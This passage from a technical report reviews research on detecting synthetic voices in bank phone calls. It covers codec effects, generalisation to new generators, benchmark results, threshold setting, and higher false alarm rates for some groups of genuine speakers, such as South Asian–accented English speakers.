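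The seven detectors also differ in size and training data, so the labelling may not explain the whole difference. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* gives a cleaner test because it kept the detector and the recordings the same and changed only the labels. Its XLS-R and AASIST detector, trained with fakes from codec-based generators, had an EER of 10.7% when the genuine test speech was uncompressed and 22.1% when it had been through neural codecs. Adding genuine speech compressed with one codec, DAC, and labelling it fake raised the EER to 30.6% on the codec-processed speech and 16.0% on the uncompressed speech. Because DAC preserves the original sound well, labelling its output fake also lowered the average score of uncompressed human speech from 4.5 to 0.7, on a scale where higher means more genuine.

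Labelling compressed human speech as genuine had the opposite effect. With another codec, Mimi, it lowered the EER on compressed genuine speech to 11.3%, but raised the EER on fakes from CSM, a generator that uses Mimi's decoder, from 7.5% to 14.3%.

Abdullah and colleagues tried a different remedy, called PCL-NET. Each training clip, genuine or synthetic, gets a compressed copy that keeps the original label. The detector is penalised for classification errors and also for any difference between the features it computes for the two copies:

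total penalty = classification error + 0.7 × average distance between the paired features

The second term pushes the detector to ignore the codec's changes. The table compares two versions of the detector, one trained with a random choice among the seven codecs and one trained only on uncompressed speech.

| Test set | EER, uncompressed, without remedy | EER, uncompressed, with remedy | EER, neural codecs, without remedy | EER, neural codecs, with remedy |
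|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 8.3% | 18.0% | 23.5% | 23.4% |
| Fake-or-Real | 11.4% | 2.2% | 41.9% | 9.8% |

Nearly all the gain came from one collection. On In-the-Wild, the remedy did not help with compressed clips and more than doubled the error on uncompressed ones. It also made detection worse for the fakes that the disputed training method was meant to catch. On a set of speech from codec-based generators, PCL-NET had an EER of 31.3%, compared with 21.8% without the remedy. XLS-R-2B, which had the strongest bias against codecs in these tests, had the lowest EER on that set, at 3.7%.

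Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, worked on the codec instead. To see whether errors came from compressing genuine speech or compressing fakes, they paired compressed genuine speech with uncompressed fakes, then did the reverse. At low rates, DAC and EnCodec did most of their damage by making genuine speech look fake, whereas X-Codec mainly hid the fakes. The researchers then retrained DAC with a detector's output as part of its training objective. At 0.5 kbit/s, AASIST's EER fell from 63.5% to 13.7%, and two detectors not used in the retraining also improved. The original EER was above 50%, which means that genuine clips tended to look more fake than the fakes did, so no ordinary threshold could have helped.

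Most phone calls don't use neural codecs, and ordinary calls use bitrates far above 0.5 kbit/s, so the results for conventional codecs are closer to a bank's situation. Abdullah and colleagues compressed each clip with MP3, AAC or Opus, chosen at random. At 12 kbit/s, about the top rate of narrowband AMR, XLS-R-2B's EER on Fake-or-Real rose from 1.0% to 35.7%. At 96 kbit/s, it was 1.1%.

### When software cleans up a voice

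There is little direct evidence on how noise suppression affects false alarms for genuine callers. The closest comes from *What Counts as Real?*, in which Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) ran audiobook recordings through Sidon, a program that restores poor audio by generating a cleaner version of the speech. They tested a large detector already trained to accept human speech with an altered voice quality, such as a breathy or creaky one. It still classed 88% of the restored human speech as synthetic. Its EER was 38%, so changing the threshold would not have solved the problem. After they added Sidon's output to the training data, the detector wrongly flagged about 12% of the restored human speech, and the EER fell to 2.3%. A detector may need training on each kind of processing before it stops mistaking it for synthesis.

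Sidon is a harsher test than a phone's ordinary noise suppression, which mostly reduces noise without regenerating the voice. Cleaning can even help detection. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) reports that running damaged clips through a commercial enhancement tool first made detectors significantly more robust, especially to noise and MP3 compression. Cleaning removes distortions that confuse a detector but adds traces of its own, and which effect matters more probably depends on the detector's training data.

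### Training on imitation phone calls

Developers usually prepare detectors for phone calls by degrading the training clips. They narrow the frequency band, run the audio through codecs, add noise and delete packets, but keep each clip's label as genuine or synthetic. If genuine and synthetic clips get the same treatment, the damage doesn't predict the label, so the detector has to rely on other features.

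Shi and colleagues trained detectors on speech passed through six codecs (AMR-WB, EVS, IVAS, Opus, SILK and Speex), each with 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of packets lost, which gave about 1.8 million training and validation clips. On test clips with the same codecs and loss rates, their best detector had an equal error rate of 0.10% without packet loss and 0.34% with 20% loss. AASIST, trained on the same data, went from 0.26% to 0.77%. Errors were lowest for Opus and highest for EVS, the codec in current mobile calls, but the gap was small.

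Detectors did worse under conditions missing from their training data. With three of the codecs and the two highest loss rates left out of training, the equal error rate (EER) ranged from 2.4% to 10.3%, depending on which acoustic features the detector used. Some of the older detectors also did worse on clean clips than on compressed ones, because the training set had no clean clips.

These results show that evidence of synthesis can survive packet loss, but a live network differs from the simulation in several ways. Shi and colleagues left out delay variation, echo, loudspeakers, mobile background noise, the G.711 codec and calls recoded between networks. Real networks also tend to lose several packets in a row, which leaves longer gaps to fill. A simulator can only reproduce processing that its developers know about, and makers of handsets and calling apps seldom publish how they process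 audio.

*RTCFake* avoids some of this by sending speech from one computer to another through seven real calling services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. When trained only on original files, its detector had an EER of 5.4% on originals and 13.8% on transmitted files. Adding transmitted speech to the training data cut the error on transmitted speech to 8.6%, recovering about three-fifths of the loss. The added speech came only from Zoom and QQ, and the error was 4.9% on Zoom but 12.2% on Telegram. Matching paired copies of each clip, much as PCL-NET does but one speech sound at a time, cut the average error to 6.8%. The researchers discarded recordings whose words a speech recogniser could no longer match to the original, so the worst connections are missing from the results.

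The replay track of ASVspoof 2021, separate from the telephone track, also showed that detectors can perform differently on simulated and real recordings. The organisers tested detectors on speech replayed through loudspeakers in real rooms and on simulations of the same rooms. Four of the ten best entries scored above 0.99 on the simulated set, almost as bad as having no detector, although they did much better on the real recordings.

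### Fakes sent through real phone calls

*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, comes closest to a bank's conditions. The researchers placed automated calls to a staged call centre from two models of smartphone. They fed synthetic speech into the phones by Bluetooth or cable, or played it to them through a studio monitor or a portable loudspeaker. This produced about 64,000 synthetic clips. They also sent nearly 6,000 genuine clips through the phones, so that telephone processing would not by itself mark a clip as fake.

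The test set, Fraud Academy, consists of real phone calls in which 80 people played honest customers and fraudsters and talked to call-centre agents. The participants used at least 16 types of phone and ten text-to-speech tools of their choice. The set has 1,143 genuine and 1,120 synthetic segments, and none of it was used for training.

All the detectors were trained with simulated codecs, volume changes and other distortions, but those trained only on public and laboratory data still did much worse on Fraud Academy than on laboratory tests. Adding the recorded phone calls to the training data improved results on the real calls more than adding a set of processed clips almost seven times as large, and adding both worked best overall. Trained on both, the strongest detector caught 88.2% of injected fakes and 76.3% of fakes played through a loudspeaker, at a threshold that flagged 1% of genuine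 speech. At a base rate of 1 fake in 1,000, 8% of alarms would be correct for injected fakes and 7% for those played through a loudspeaker.

The team set the threshold on the test calls, so the 1% doesn't show how often the detector would flag genuine callers. The test set also has only 1,143 genuine segments from at most 80 people, far too few to test a false alarm rate of 0.01%.

The larger set of processed clips also used the labelling that Abdullah and colleagues criticise, since part of it was human speech passed through neural codecs and similar software and marked as fake. One of those codecs was EnCodec, so the team removed the two EnCodec conditions from its ASVspoof 5 test. The study therefore can't show how its detectors treat genuine speech compressed with EnCodec. On the rest of ASVspoof 5, adding these clips to the public and laboratory data cut the EER from 8.2% to 5.5% but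 slightly raised the share of fakes missed at 1% false alarms, from 46.7% to 48.4%. A small group of genuine clips with very high scores could have this effect, because they determine the threshold at such a low false alarm rate.

### One threshold for many kinds of line

A bank receives calls from landlines, mobiles and internet apps. If each kind of line shifts the scores by a different amount, a single threshold can perform poorly even when the detector ranks callers well on every line. Delgado and colleagues checked for such shifts between their seven laboratory test sets. The strongest detector's EER was 4.8% with one threshold for all seven and averaged 4.8% with a separate threshold for each, so its scores had hardly shifted between sets. Delgado and colleagues did not publish the same comparison by type of phone line.

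Suppose 90,000 of a bank's callers have good lines, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and 10,000 have heavily compressed lines, with a rate of 1%. The detector wrongly flags 90 people in the first group and 100 in the second, so more than half of the false alarms fall on a tenth of the callers. The bank can't see this difference from its overall rate of 0.19%.

The bank could use its own traffic to set a separate threshold for each kind of line, so that one call in 1,000 scores above the threshold on each. This would correct a shift in the scores. Where compression has made the detector worse at ranking synthetic voices above real ones, the higher threshold on bad lines will let more synthetic voices through. The bank may also be unable to sort its calls by line type, since its phone system can identify the codec on the last leg of a call but often not the codecs on earlier legs.

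Separate thresholds can also hide an attack. Suppose most synthetic callers use internet calling services, and the bank keeps adjusting its threshold for internet calls to flag one in 1,000. It will flag that share whether 0.1% or 5% of those calls are synthetic. To detect the increase, the bank would need to set the threshold using calls from a period when it believes few were synthetic, leave it unchanged, and watch whether the share of flagged calls rises.

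## Do detectors catch voices from generators they were not trained on?

They often do, but their detection rate can fall a long way, and their scores on familiar generators don't show how far. Detectors learn from the fakes that existed when they were trained, and new voice generators keep appearing. Three well-known detectors trained on older fakes did little better than guessing on recordings that circulated online in 2024. The best detectors of 2026 have far lower error rates, but the main public tests of them use fakes from 2024 or earlier.

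### What a detector learns from a generator

Different waveform generators leave different irregularities in the sound, and training pushes a detector to learn only those that separate its synthetic training clips from its genuine ones. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes an XLS-R and AASIST detector that had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.83% on the generators that supplied its training data but did far worse on eight newer text-to-speech systems. The researchers attribute this to training clips made with vocoders, a common type of waveform generator, which taught the detector to rely on narrow cues such as breaks in the sound wave's phase.

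Detectors can sometimes catch voices from unfamiliar generators with few errors. Only two of the 13 generators used to make the test fakes in ASVspoof 2019 reuse algorithms from the training set, according to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*. The best detectors trained on the contest's data still have equal error rates of about 0.2% on its test. Generators often share components, so a new one may leave traces that a detector has already learned to detect. The test recordings also closely resemble the training recordings.

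Detectors that rely on familiar components can also flag genuine callers as synthetic. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used detector, trained on ASVspoof 2019, on a large collection of datasets. The detector flagged 82% of genuine speech that had been through speech-enhancement software, some of which rebuilds the voice much as a generator does.

### Silence and studio sound

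Detectors can also use the silence around the speech as a shortcut, because in ASVspoof 2019 it is longer in genuine clips than in synthetic ones. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found that a model given only the length of the opening silence classified up to 85% of clips correctly. When they trimmed the silences, RawNet2's EER rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* found the same weakness in newer classifiers built on WavLM. Trimming only the test clips raised their EERs by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points.

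Detectors can also use what the silence contains. Some generators fill pauses with exact digital zeros, whereas a real recording keeps faint room noise, according to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026). The study trimmed silence from the ASVspoof data so that its detectors would have to use the speech itself.

On phone calls, a detector that relies on shortcuts such as silence at the start of a clip or recording quality can mistake real callers for fakes. A bank's software decides where each clip begins, so a customer who is already talking at that point may resemble a fake. A detector trained only on studio recordings of human speech may also flag a real person calling from an ordinary kitchen.

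### In-the-Wild and Deepfake-Eval-2024

In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) created the In-the-Wild collection to test detectors outside the laboratory. They cut 17.2 hours of synthetic speech from 219 online video and audio files advertised as deepfakes. They then collected 20.7 hours of genuine speech by the public figures the deepfakes imitated, matching the style and background noise where they could.

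Müller et al. (2022) rebuilt 12 detector designs and trained them all on data from the ASVspoof 2019 contest. RawGAT-ST did best on the contest's own test, with an equal error rate (EER) of 1.2%, but its EER was 37.2% on In-the-Wild, a set of real and fake recordings collected from the internet. The lowest EER of any design on In-the-Wild was 33.9%, and many were above 50%, which is worse than guessing.

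The researchers then added the contest's test clips, with 11 more generators, to the training data of the detector that had done best on In-the-Wild. Its EER there barely changed, at 33.1%. In-the-Wild differs from ASVspoof in its speakers, microphones and compression as well as its generators, and this result suggests that the recordings caused much of the drop in performance.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that people on social media or the detection site TrueMedia.org had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. They ran three downloadable detectors on it, then fine-tuned each on 60% of the collection and tested each on the rest.

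| Detector | AUC on ASVspoof 2019 | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Genuine / synthetic clips flagged | Genuine / synthetic clips flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 63% / 51% | 12% / 76% |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 36% / 39% | 33% / 91% |
| P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 100% / 100% | 12% / 82% |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Before fine-tuning, AASIST flagged genuine clips more often than synthetic ones, and P3, which uses a pretrained speech model, flagged every clip. Fine-tuning helped a lot, but the lowest false alarm rate was still 12%.

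The best commercial detector was right on 89% of the audio. Its published precision and detection rate imply a false alarm rate of about 7%, so if one call in 1,000 were synthetic, only a little over 1% of its alarms would be correct. The collection is harder than ordinary audio, because users often submitted clips they couldn't judge. It also favours the commercial products, because when the labellers couldn't trace a clip's source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors did and it had some audible sign of being fake.

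### Missed callers and a steady number of alarms

When criminals switch to a new generator, the scores of genuine callers stay the same, so at a fixed threshold the false alarm rate doesn't change and only the detection rate falls. The table shows the effect of a fall in the detection rate from 99% to 60% for the bank with a million calls, 1,000 of them synthetic, and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| | Detection rate 99% | Detection rate 60% |
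|---|---|---|
| Synthetic callers flagged | 990 | 600 |
| Synthetic callers missed | 10 | 400 |
| Genuine callers flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Alarms per synthetic caller caught | 11 | 18 |
| Synthetic callers among calls with no alarm | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

Precision drops by about a third, and the number of missed synthetic callers rises fortyfold. The bank would have trouble noticing, because its alarms fall by less than 4%, from 10,980 to 10,590, and a slightly quieter month would cause the same drop.

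A detector that catches 60% of synthetic callers on average may catch far fewer of those who use unfamiliar generators. If half the synthetic callers use familiar generators and the detector catches 99% of them, it catches only 21% of the other half. Some criminals will look for tools that detectors miss, so the detection rate for fraudsters may be lower than for synthetic callers in general.

If the bank had to lower the threshold until the detector flagged 10% of genuine callers in order to catch 99% of synthetic calls again, it would have 99,900 false alarms and a precision of 1%.

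### Fourteen test sets and one threshold

*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) tests every detector on the same 14 public datasets. Its first ranking had 12 open detectors, 11 of them trained on ASVspoof 2019. Nine of those 11 had equal error rates of about 1% or less on the ASVspoof 2019 test set, but none came close to that across the other datasets.

Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026) presents a new detector and a more recent version of the ranking. The table gives EERs for some of the systems. CodecFake is mostly speech rebuilt by neural codecs, and SONAR contains speech from fairly recent text-to-speech systems. The pooled EER is calculated on the clips from all 14 datasets together, using a single threshold.

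| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | CodecFake | SONAR | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (open) | 0.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 57.5% | 32.8% |
| XLSR+SLS (open) | 0.2% | 7.5% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 16.1% |
| MoLEx | 0.3% | 0.03% | 32.4% | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| Whispeak | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 8.1% |
| Hiya | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Resemble (3B model) | 2.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
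| Modulate | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Teffic-Audio | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The pooled EER is the most useful column for a bank, because a bank has to cover many kinds of audio with few thresholds. Whispeak does well on most of the datasets separately but needs a different threshold for some of them. Its pooled EER is uncertain. Dowerah and colleagues gave it as 3.0% in 2025, although its EERs on the separate datasets were almost the same then as now. Teffic-Audio's pooled EER is close to 1.2%, the average of its separate EERs, so one threshold works for it on nearly all the datasets.

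Even at that threshold, which flags 98.5% of synthetic clips and 1.5% of genuine ones, only about 6% of alarms would be correct if 1 in 1,000 clips were synthetic.

The ranking also gives detectors credit for some false alarms, because the "fake" clips in CodecFake and in LibriSeVoc, another of the 14, include human recordings that researchers passed through codecs or vocoders.

### Generalisation or familiar material?

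Teffic-Audio trained on 4.6 million synthetic clips from public datasets, including training portions of collections used in the ranking. By a count of its sources, ten of the 14 tests come from collections that also supplied training data. Two others are from ASVspoof 2021, whose genuine speech mostly comes from the same recording chamber as the 2019 contest's. Amphion Team point out that many of these tests use different generators from the matching training data, so a good score still requires some generalisation.

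Teffic-Audio's EERs on the two remaining collections, In-the-Wild and SONAR, are 1.3% and 0.3%. These are impressive results on collections it wasn't trained on, but In-the-Wild dates from 2022 and SONAR from 2024. Its training data run to 2025 and include one collection that covers 58 generators, so they may contain speech from the generators used in these tests, or from closely related ones, under other names.

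MoLEx has an EER of 0.03% on In-the-Wild but 32% on CodecFake. The gap could mean that its training data included In-the-Wild or something very like it, though the scores alone aren't proof. Dowerah and colleagues plan to publish future test sets without labels to reduce the risk of leaks.

### The argument that detectors will not generalise

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, from September 2025, argues that developers can never collect enough training data. If a detector needs *n* examples of every combination of conditions, then

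clips needed = *n* × devices × rooms × codecs × speaking styles × accents × generators × …

Twenty handsets, ten rooms, ten codecs, ten accents and 50 generators make a million combinations, and one more generator adds 20,000. The paper calls the growing gap between the combinations needed and the data available "coverage debt". It also argues that better generators will produce speech that overlaps with the natural variety of human speech, which would leave some errors that no amount of data could remove.

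One test of this question used results from an earlier study, combining the best of its three detectors with more than 160 sets of synthetic speech published between 2019 and 2024. Each set was paired with nine collections of genuine speech, and each pair had its own equal error rate (EER). Errors were low for fakes from 2019 and 2021 and modest for 2022, then rose sharply for 2024 with nearly every kind of genuine speech. Meetings, interviews and social-media clips were the hardest, and read speech was the easiest. Because every collection was paired with the same synthetic sets, this difference must come from the genuine speech. Results on read speech are therefore likely to understate a bank's error rates, since its callers don't read from a script.

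The 2026 scores count against part of this argument. The researchers expected detectors weaker than theirs to do no better, but later detectors have done far better on 2024 material. Detectors also don't seem to need training on every combination of codec and generator. Amphion Team's training software applied one or two random distortions, such as an echo, a phone codec or lost packets, to half of its clips. These distortions, a change in sampling and extra genuine speech cut the pooled EER from 7.2% to 1.5%, and most of the gain came from the distortions. A detector that had to learn each pairing separately would have gained much less.

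*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) also weakens the case for a steady decline in detector accuracy. Its detector was right on 94.5% of clips in a test covering 138 synthesis systems, compared with 95.5% in a 2021 study. Human listeners' accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so a bank that asked its agents to confirm alarms by ear would wrongly suspect many customers.

Neither result tests the prediction about how detectors will handle generators that don't exist yet.

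### A test by release date

A fair test would freeze a detector and its threshold on a known date, then run it on speech from generators released later. It would use the same genuine recordings throughout, so that only the generator changed, and report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate for each month after the freeze. The genuine recordings should be phone conversations from many people. A vendor could run this test on its own archive of old detector versions.

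In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana and Diko (2025) trained video deepfake detectors on seven years of generators in order of appearance and, at each stage, measured how well the detectors caught generators that came later. The AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing, which Fontana and Diko attribute to the unique imprint of each generator. The result may not carry over to speech, where detectors have coped with some unseen generators, but it shows how much results can change when detectors are tested only on generators newer than those they were trained on.

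Partial evidence suggests that older detectors lose much of their accuracy on speech from newer generators. Nine of the 11 downloadable detectors in the Podonos comparison correctly classify only 48% to 63% of its half-synthetic clips, which Selvarajan and colleagues attribute to training data that predate current voice cloning. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* tested several types of detector on speech from three recent generators, Dia2, Maya1 and MeloTTS, and found that no type worked on all three.

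### Broader data and pretrained models

Training a detector on more generators raises its detection rate, but adding only generators can increase false alarms. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection*, trained the same detector on two different mixtures and tested both versions on In-the-Wild. When the mixture had over 100 generators but few human speakers, most of the detector's errors were genuine speech flagged as fake. When it had many speakers but few generators, most were missed fakes.

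To balance false alarms and missed fakes, the first detector had to flag only clips to which it gave a fake probability above about 96%, while the second had to flag anything above about 3%. A bank using the conventional 50% threshold would have had many false alarms with the first and many missed fakes with the second. Training on both mixtures raised accuracy at the 50% threshold from 71% and 75% to 80%, and fine-tuning the underlying speech model raised it to 87%.

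Amphion Team's experiments also support adding human speech to the training data. Nearly two million extra genuine clips cut the pooled EER from 6.5% to 5.4%, but the error on the ASVspoof 2021 telephone set rose from 6.8% to 8.0%.

Training data can matter more than a detector's design. With Amphion Team's training, AASIST's EER on In-the-Wild fell from 43% to 2.2%, but its EER on ASVspoof 2019 rose from 0.8% to 16.2%. A detector built on a large pretrained speech model can learn from more varied data than a tiny network like AASIST. With the same training, the pooled EER was 15.7% for AASIST, 6.1% for a detector using XLS-R and 1.5% for Teffic-Audio, which uses the pretrained model w2v-BERT 2.0. Pretraining alone doesn't protect genuine callers, since the detector that flagged most genuine In-the-Wild clips at its old threshold was also built on XLS-R.

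### Learning what human speech is like

One-class training is meant to avoid dependence on known fakes. Zhang, Jiang and Duan (2020), in *One-class Learning Towards Synthetic Voice Spoofing Detection*, trained a detector to gather genuine speech into a compact region and push fakes away from it, hoping that unknown fakes would also fall outside. Their method still uses labelled fakes in training.

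Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, went further and used only genuine speech. They described the 2,580 genuine training clips of ASVspoof 2019 by their average features and by how much those features vary, and scored each new clip by its distance from the average. For a single feature, the distance is

distance = |*z* − *μ*| / *σ*

where *z* is the clip's value, *μ* the average and *σ* the standard deviation among genuine clips. Suppose genuine clips average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the detector flags anything more than three deviations away. It catches a synthetic voice at 17, along with a human caller at 17 who has an unusual voice or a poor line. Allowing four deviations clears the human and lets the synthetic voice through. Nothing in the method separates strange from synthetic, so a tighter boundary catches more unknown generators and flags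 more unusual people.

The method, which was trained without fakes, had an equal error rate (EER) of 8.5% on the contest's own test, close to the 7.9% of a comparable detector trained with them. On the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake set, which has other generators and compression, its EER was 22.1%, against 14.9% for the other detector. It did worse on the new fakes, probably because the genuine speech had changed as well.

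Niekurzak and colleagues also tried using unlabelled audio to reset the threshold. This worked on audio from the original source, even when 10% of it was synthetic, but on the 2021 set, detection at low false alarm rates collapsed. A bank that sets its threshold from its own calls runs the same risk.

Other researchers have loosened the boundary by using several centres instead of one. In *SAMO*, Ding, Zhang and Duan (2022) argue that a single compact region ignores differences between speakers, so they group genuine speech around a number of speakers. In *QAMO*, Truong, Liu and colleagues (2025) use centres for different levels of speech quality. SAMO lowered the EER on ASVspoof 2019 by 38% relative to earlier single detectors. However, ASVspoof 2019 contains few kinds of human speech, and extra centres can reduce false alarms only for callers who resemble someone in the training data.

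### Retraining

Once developers have samples from a new generator, retraining a detector on them works well. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured a detector's equal error rate (EER) at 19.4% on speech from an updated text-to-speech system. After they retrained the detector on the updated system's output for one set of speakers, its EER on another set was 7.5%. The detector also got better at detecting the original version, which wasn't in the new training data.

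Fine-tuning a detector on new fakes alone is the quickest way to update it, but the detector may then forget how to catch old ones, as *Traceback Translators Against Forgetting in Continual Fake Speech Detection* (2026) explains. Full retraining avoids this but needs the original data, which developers can't always get. Forgetting would be a problem for a bank, since many of the synthetic callers that Pindrop has described use basic artificial voices. Fontana and Diko's video detectors kept most of their earlier skill while updating 155 times faster than full retraining, so the problem may be manageable in speech too.

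Retraining can also change which genuine callers a detector flags. An update that adds generators but no new human speech makes the training data more like Pham and colleagues' first mixture, which led to errors on real people's speech. Each version may also score calls on a different scale, so the old threshold may not give the same false alarm rate. A bank has to measure the rate again for every version. It can do this by running the new version silently beside the old one and investigating the calls that only the new one flags.

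## Which genuine speakers are wrongly flagged most often?

In published tests, the evidence of more frequent false flags is clearest for people who speak English with a South Asian accent and weaker for people who stutter. Results for gender and age conflict, and which group is wrongly flagged more often changes with the detector in many cases. Most of the tests used research detectors that are weaker than current products, so they are better evidence that such gaps exist than of how large the gaps are on a bank's calls today.

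### How an average hides a group

Suppose 5% of a bank's genuine callers belong to a group with a false alarm rate of 10%, and the rate for everyone else is 1%. Of 999,000 genuine calls, 49,950 come from the group and cause 4,995 false alarms. The other 949,050 cause about 9,490. So 5% of genuine callers account for 34% of the false alarms.

For a group that makes up a share *p* of genuine callers and has *r* times the false alarm rate of the others, the calculation is

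group's share of false alarms = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

The bank's overall false alarm rate would be 1.45%, but a test that left the group out would give 1%. If one caller in 1,000 had a synthetic voice in both the majority and the group, and the detector caught 99% of them, about 9% of alarms would be correct for the majority and 1% for the group.

### Six detectors and five English accents

Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study of these differences, *FairSSD*. They built 28 test sets using about 0.9 million genuine English clips from Mozilla Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings labelled with gender, age group and accent. Every set had the same synthetic clips, so only the genuine speakers changed.

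All six detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, and their average EER on that contest's own test was 5.3%. The researchers set the thresholds on that test and did not adjust them afterward, much as a buyer might keep a detector's factory settings.

Most of the detectors performed badly for every group. One, which used hand-made features, flagged every genuine clip at this threshold, and another flagged more than 98%. These two show little difference between groups only because they flagged nearly every clip. The accent results are most informative for Wav2Vec2-AASIST, which combines a pretrained speech model with the AASIST classifier and had an EER of 0.23% on the contest's test. The table gives its false alarm rates per clip for speakers in their twenties. The lower threshold is the contest's EER point, and the higher one misses 8% of the contest's synthetic clips.

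| Accent | Women, lower threshold | Men, lower threshold | Women, higher threshold | Men, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 21.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| American | 29.3% | 27.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| British | 33.9% | 26.8% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Australian | 61.5% | 21.8% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| South Asian | 73.8% | 55.1% | 27.5% | 6.8% |

At the lower threshold, the detector flagged South Asian women 52 percentage points more often than Canadian women. The higher threshold cut the false alarm rate for both groups, but South Asian women went from being flagged about 3 times as often as Canadian women to about 30 times as often. If South Asian women made up 5% of callers and everyone else were flagged at the Canadian women's rate, raising the threshold would increase South Asian women's share of the false alarms from 15% to 61%. A bank that raises its threshold can therefore have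 far fewer false alarms while concentrating them more heavily on one group of callers.

A separate threshold for South Asian women would not have closed the gap, because the detector was worse at telling their voices from synthetic ones. Their equal error rate was 18.6%, compared with 2.3% for Canadian women.

The Australian figures suggest that accent doesn't explain every row. At the lower threshold, Australian women had the second-highest rate of the five accents, and Australian men the lowest. An accent should affect both, so particular volunteers or microphones may explain part of the difference. Yadav and colleagues drew each sample of clips five times, found little variation between draws, and concluded that the results depended on demographics. But they counted the clips in each group, not the people, so a few prolific volunteers could have supplied most of a group's clips. The five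 draws would still have agreed, because they all came from the same pool.

The South Asian result is firmer because it appears for both sexes at both thresholds. Yadav and colleagues suggest the cause is training data dominated by American accents. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same detector flagged Canadian women and Australian men less often than Americans.

### Stuttered speech and its missing control

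Yadav and colleagues also ran the six detectors on 21,855 clips of stuttered speech from podcasts with people who stutter. At the threshold carried over from ASVspoof 2019, the detectors flagged 82% of the clips on average. Their average EER was 36.3%, compared with 5.3% on the ASVspoof 2019 data. The researchers concluded that all the detectors misclassify stuttered speech more often than fluent speech.

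The comparison doesn't support that conclusion because the two groups were recorded differently. The fluent speakers, taken from the contest, mostly read aloud in one quiet chamber, while the people who stutter were talking on podcasts. That difference can make a detector's threshold unreliable even when nobody stutters. The study's accent results include a better comparison group, fluent American men in their twenties from Common Voice.

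| Detector | EER, ASVspoof 2019 | Stuttered clips flagged | Fluent men's clips flagged | EER, stuttered | EER, fluent men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSSDNet | 1.6% | 88.1% | 98.3% | 34.1% | 46.7% |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | 0.2% | 70.0% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 3.8% |
| Spec-ResNet | 10.1% | 96.4% | 99.7% | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PS3DT | 4.5% | 52.0% | 75.1% | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| LFCC-GMMs | 3.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 49.1% | 68.7% |
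| MFCC-ResNet | 11.6% | 87.4% | 85.5% | 46.9% | 43.6% |
| Average | 5.3% | 81.9% | 81.0% | 36.3% | 42.3% |

On average, the detectors flagged fluent men as often as people who stutter and had a higher equal error rate (EER) for the fluent men. The jump from 5.3% to 36.3% therefore occurred with almost any speech from outside the contest.

Wav2Vec2-AASIST is the exception, and the best of the six on the contest's test. It flagged 70% of stuttered clips and 27% of the fluent men's clips. At the higher threshold, it flagged 25% and 2.7%. The gap may be due to stuttering, the podcast recordings, or both. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* found conversational recordings consistently harder to classify than read speech, and some podcasters clean their audio with the kind of enhancement software that led Zhu and colleagues' detector to flag 82% of genuine clips. The stuttering labels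 also include "um" and "uh", which fluent speakers say too.

A fair test would compare clips of the same person, from the same podcast episode, with and without a stutter, so that the voice, microphone and editing stay the same. Comparing the clips without a stutter to clips of fluent guests on the same programmes would show whether the detector reacts to people who stutter even when they are not stuttering. Both groups should be talking freely, and the tester should set the threshold in advance using other people's calls.

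The test would also need enough people in each group. With one call per person, distinguishing a false alarm rate of 10% from one of 1% takes about 100 people per group, and distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. These figures come from the usual formula for comparing two proportions, with an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% significance level.

All six detectors also predate the systems of 2026, which have far lower false alarm rates overall. Better detectors may still wrongly flag some groups of speakers more often than others. On one multilingual collection, most of the false alarms from Selvarajan and colleagues' ARCAS detector came from Polish speech.

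### Men and women

Yadav and colleagues found that most of their detectors flagged men more often than women. The largest gap was for PS3DT, which flagged 81% of clips from American men in their thirties and 42% of those from women of the same age. Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged slightly more women than men in their twenties and thirties, but many more men than women in their sixties.

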